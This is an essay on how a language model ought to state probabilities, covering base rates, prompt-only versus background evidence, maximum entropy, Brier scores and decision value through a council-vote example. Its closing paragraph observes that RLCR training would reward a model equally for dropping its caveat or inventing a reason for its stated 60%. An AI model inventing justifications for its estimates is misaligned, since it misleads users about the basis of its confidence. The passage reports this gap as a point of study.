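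A model that has learned to state 0.3 for unfamiliar claims may state 0.3 for both "the plan will pass" and "the plan will not pass", so the two probabilities add up to 0.6. If the training set includes the negation of every claim, the model can learn to state the base rate of 0.3 for the original claims and 0.7 for their negations, which add up to 1.

The probability a model states that the number of stars is even has to come from training on other questions. A developer could include many parity questions whose answers the model can't know, such as whether an obscure book has an even number of words. About half of those counts would be even, so a model scored on them would learn to state 0.5. The base rate and the maximum-entropy norm agree here, but the base rate gives a reason for 0.5 that doesn't depend on the principle of indifference.

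Different methods can give different probabilities that a book in a closed box is red. A developer could photograph a thousand books, find that 120 are red, and train the model to state 0.12. This is a better answer than 1/2 or 1/3 if the book in the box resembles the photographed ones. Someone who doubts that it does still needs another way to choose a probability.

### Stated evidence and everything else

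Whether a model should use such a base rate depends on what counts as its evidence, which could be only the information in the prompt or also what the model learned in training.

To be as accurate as possible, a model should use all its relevant knowledge, not just the evidence in the prompt. Suppose a model has learned that one council passes 80% of its plans and another passes 40%, and users ask about each equally often. If the model states 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second, its average Brier score is 0.20. If the prompt gives only the council's name and the model ignores what it has learned, stating 0.5 every time, its score worsens to 0.25. Ignoring relevant, correct knowledge can't improve the expected score.

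Honesty is another reason for a model to use all its relevant knowledge. A user who asks how likely a plan is to pass normally wants the model's best estimate, and a model that leaves out some of what it knows conveys a different level of confidence than it has. A doctor who answered questions about a rash by considering only what the patient had mentioned would likewise be of little use.

The case for using only the stated evidence is strongest when someone else will combine the model's probability with other information. Suppose a planner already knows that the council passes 75% of the plans it votes on, or odds of 3 to 1. She asks a model how likely a plan is to pass when the council votes on it, and it outputs 0.75 because it has learned the same figure. If she treats this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds to get 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9, and counts the same evidence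 twice. A probability based only on a document she gave the model would be safer to combine with her own knowledge.

A number that depends only on the prompt is also easier to audit. Another person can read the same message, apply the same rule and see whether they get 0.4, whereas nobody can list everything a model learned in training. And figures learned in training can be wrong for the case at hand. Newspapers report fights over housing plans more readily than routine approvals, so a model that learned about councils from newspapers could estimate that half of all plans fail when nearly all pass.

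Sometimes the task excludes background knowledge. A user may describe a fictional council, or ask how strongly one report supports a conclusion. An employer may want a candidate's work sample judged without adjusting for how people from the same town usually perform. A model that used background knowledge in these cases would not be answering the question it was asked.

Relying on the prompt alone is still not a good default. The planner made the error because the model didn't explain that 0.75 was just the council's usual pass rate, and a short note saying so would have prevented it. Learned figures may be out of date or unrepresentative, which is a reason to give them less weight but not to ignore them. The model should use everything it knows to answer a plain question about the world, and keep to the stated evidence when the request or setting calls for it.

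The maximum-entropy norm is compatible with this. If the evidence includes a 0.2 chance of postponement and a 75% pass rate for votes that the council holds, only one distribution fits: 0.6 for passing (0.8 × 0.75), 0.2 for failing and 0.2 for postponement. The norm is then unnecessary, but it matters again if the model knows the pass rate only roughly. If the rate is somewhere between 60% and 90%, applying the norm means using the lowest value, which gives passing a probability of 0.48 (0.8 × 0.6), while the middle of the range gives 0.6. A model's knowledge from training is usually this vague, so including it changes the probabilities that the norm produces but doesn't always make the norm unnecessary.

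### Four answers about the vote

Suppose a builder tells a model that there is a 20% chance the council will postpone its vote, and asks how likely the plan is to pass. The model could answer 0.4, from the stated evidence alone; 0.6, using the 75% pass rate; or the interval from 0 to 0.8. It could also decline to give a number and explain why. Adding possible outcomes to the builder's message could change the 0.4, as the previous section showed, but it would not change the 0.6 if the pass rate stayed the same.

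The first two have a Brier score, which depends on the true chance of passing.

| True chance of passing | Expected score for 0.4 | Expected score for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

Lower scores are better, so 0.6 scores better than 0.4 if the true chance is above 0.5. If this plan is like the others the council has voted on, its chance is 0.6 and the reply of 0.6 scores better by 0.04. If the builder asked about it because it is unusually controversial, 0.4 could be closer to the true chance, but only by luck, since the model that states 0.4 did not account for the controversy either. The 0.4 reply has a lower worst-case score, 0.32 against 0.36. A reply of 0.5 would have an even lower one, since it scores 0.25 in every row, because the table scores only whether the plan passes and ignores the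 difference between failure and postponement.

The interval and the reply without a number have no comparable score, so their value depends on what the builder does next. Suppose she can reserve a crew today, which earns her $5,000 if the plan passes and costs her $5,000 if it doesn't. Reserving makes money on average when the chance of passing is above 0.5, so she reserves if the reply is 0.6 and doesn't if it is 0.4. If one of these is the true chance and she is given the other, her expected loss from the wrong decision is $1,000.

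The interval from 0 to 0.8 doesn't settle this decision, because it includes chances above and below 0.5. It would settle the decision if reserving the crew would earn the builder only $500 and still risk $5,000, because she would then need a chance above 0.91, which is higher than the top of the interval. But the interval, though correct, adds nothing to what she told the model. She could have worked out the same answer by subtracting her own 20% from 100%.

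A reply without a number can still be useful if it points to better evidence. Suppose the model writes that it can't give an estimate and suggests calling a councillor to ask how the members intend to vote. If the call revealed the outcome for certain, the builder could reserve only when the plan was going to pass. If the plan has a 0.4 chance of passing, this raises her expected profit from zero to $2,000. If the chance is 0.6, it raises her expected profit from $1,000 to $3,000. The call is worth $2,000 either way, so the model can give sound advice without choosing between 0.4 and 0.6.

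All four replies can mislead. A reader who sees "40% to pass" may conclude that the plan will probably fail, although the same distribution gives 40% to failure and 20% to postponement. Stating all three probabilities prevents this. "60% to pass" can suggest that the model has evidence about this particular plan, when it has only the council's record. A reader given the interval 0 to 0.8 may take its midpoint, 0.4, as the best guess. That is the maximum-entropy answer, which the model did not give.

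Leaving out the number causes trouble mainly when a vague word replaces it. People disagree widely about what "possible" means, so a builder who reads that approval is "possible" could reasonably reserve the crew or cancel it. "I don't know, because you've told me only about the postponement" is much harder to misread. The studies of probability words are limited evidence because they measured what people think the words mean, not what people would do after reading them in an answer. Someone who understands "60%" may still rely on it too much because it came from a model that is usually right.

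If the model knows the pass rate and has no reason to think this plan is different, 0.6 is the best of the four. The 0.4 suits a user who wants to know what the message alone implies, provided the model labels it that way. If the model knows nothing about councils, the 0.4 is hardly better than admitting ignorance, unless the builder or a program needs a number to continue.

A model could also combine these replies by writing, "I'd say about 60%. Councils like this one pass roughly three-quarters of the plans they vote on, and you put the chance of a postponement at 20%. I know nothing about this plan itself." The builder can then replace the three-quarters if she has a better estimate. A developer whose program reads only numbers could ask for the probability in one field and its basis in another.

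Current training rewards only part of such a reply. RLCR compares the 60% with the outcome, so over many votes it can teach a model to state accurate numbers. It doesn't reward the sentence saying that the model knows nothing about this plan, so a model would get the same reward if it left that sentence out or invented a reason for the 60%.
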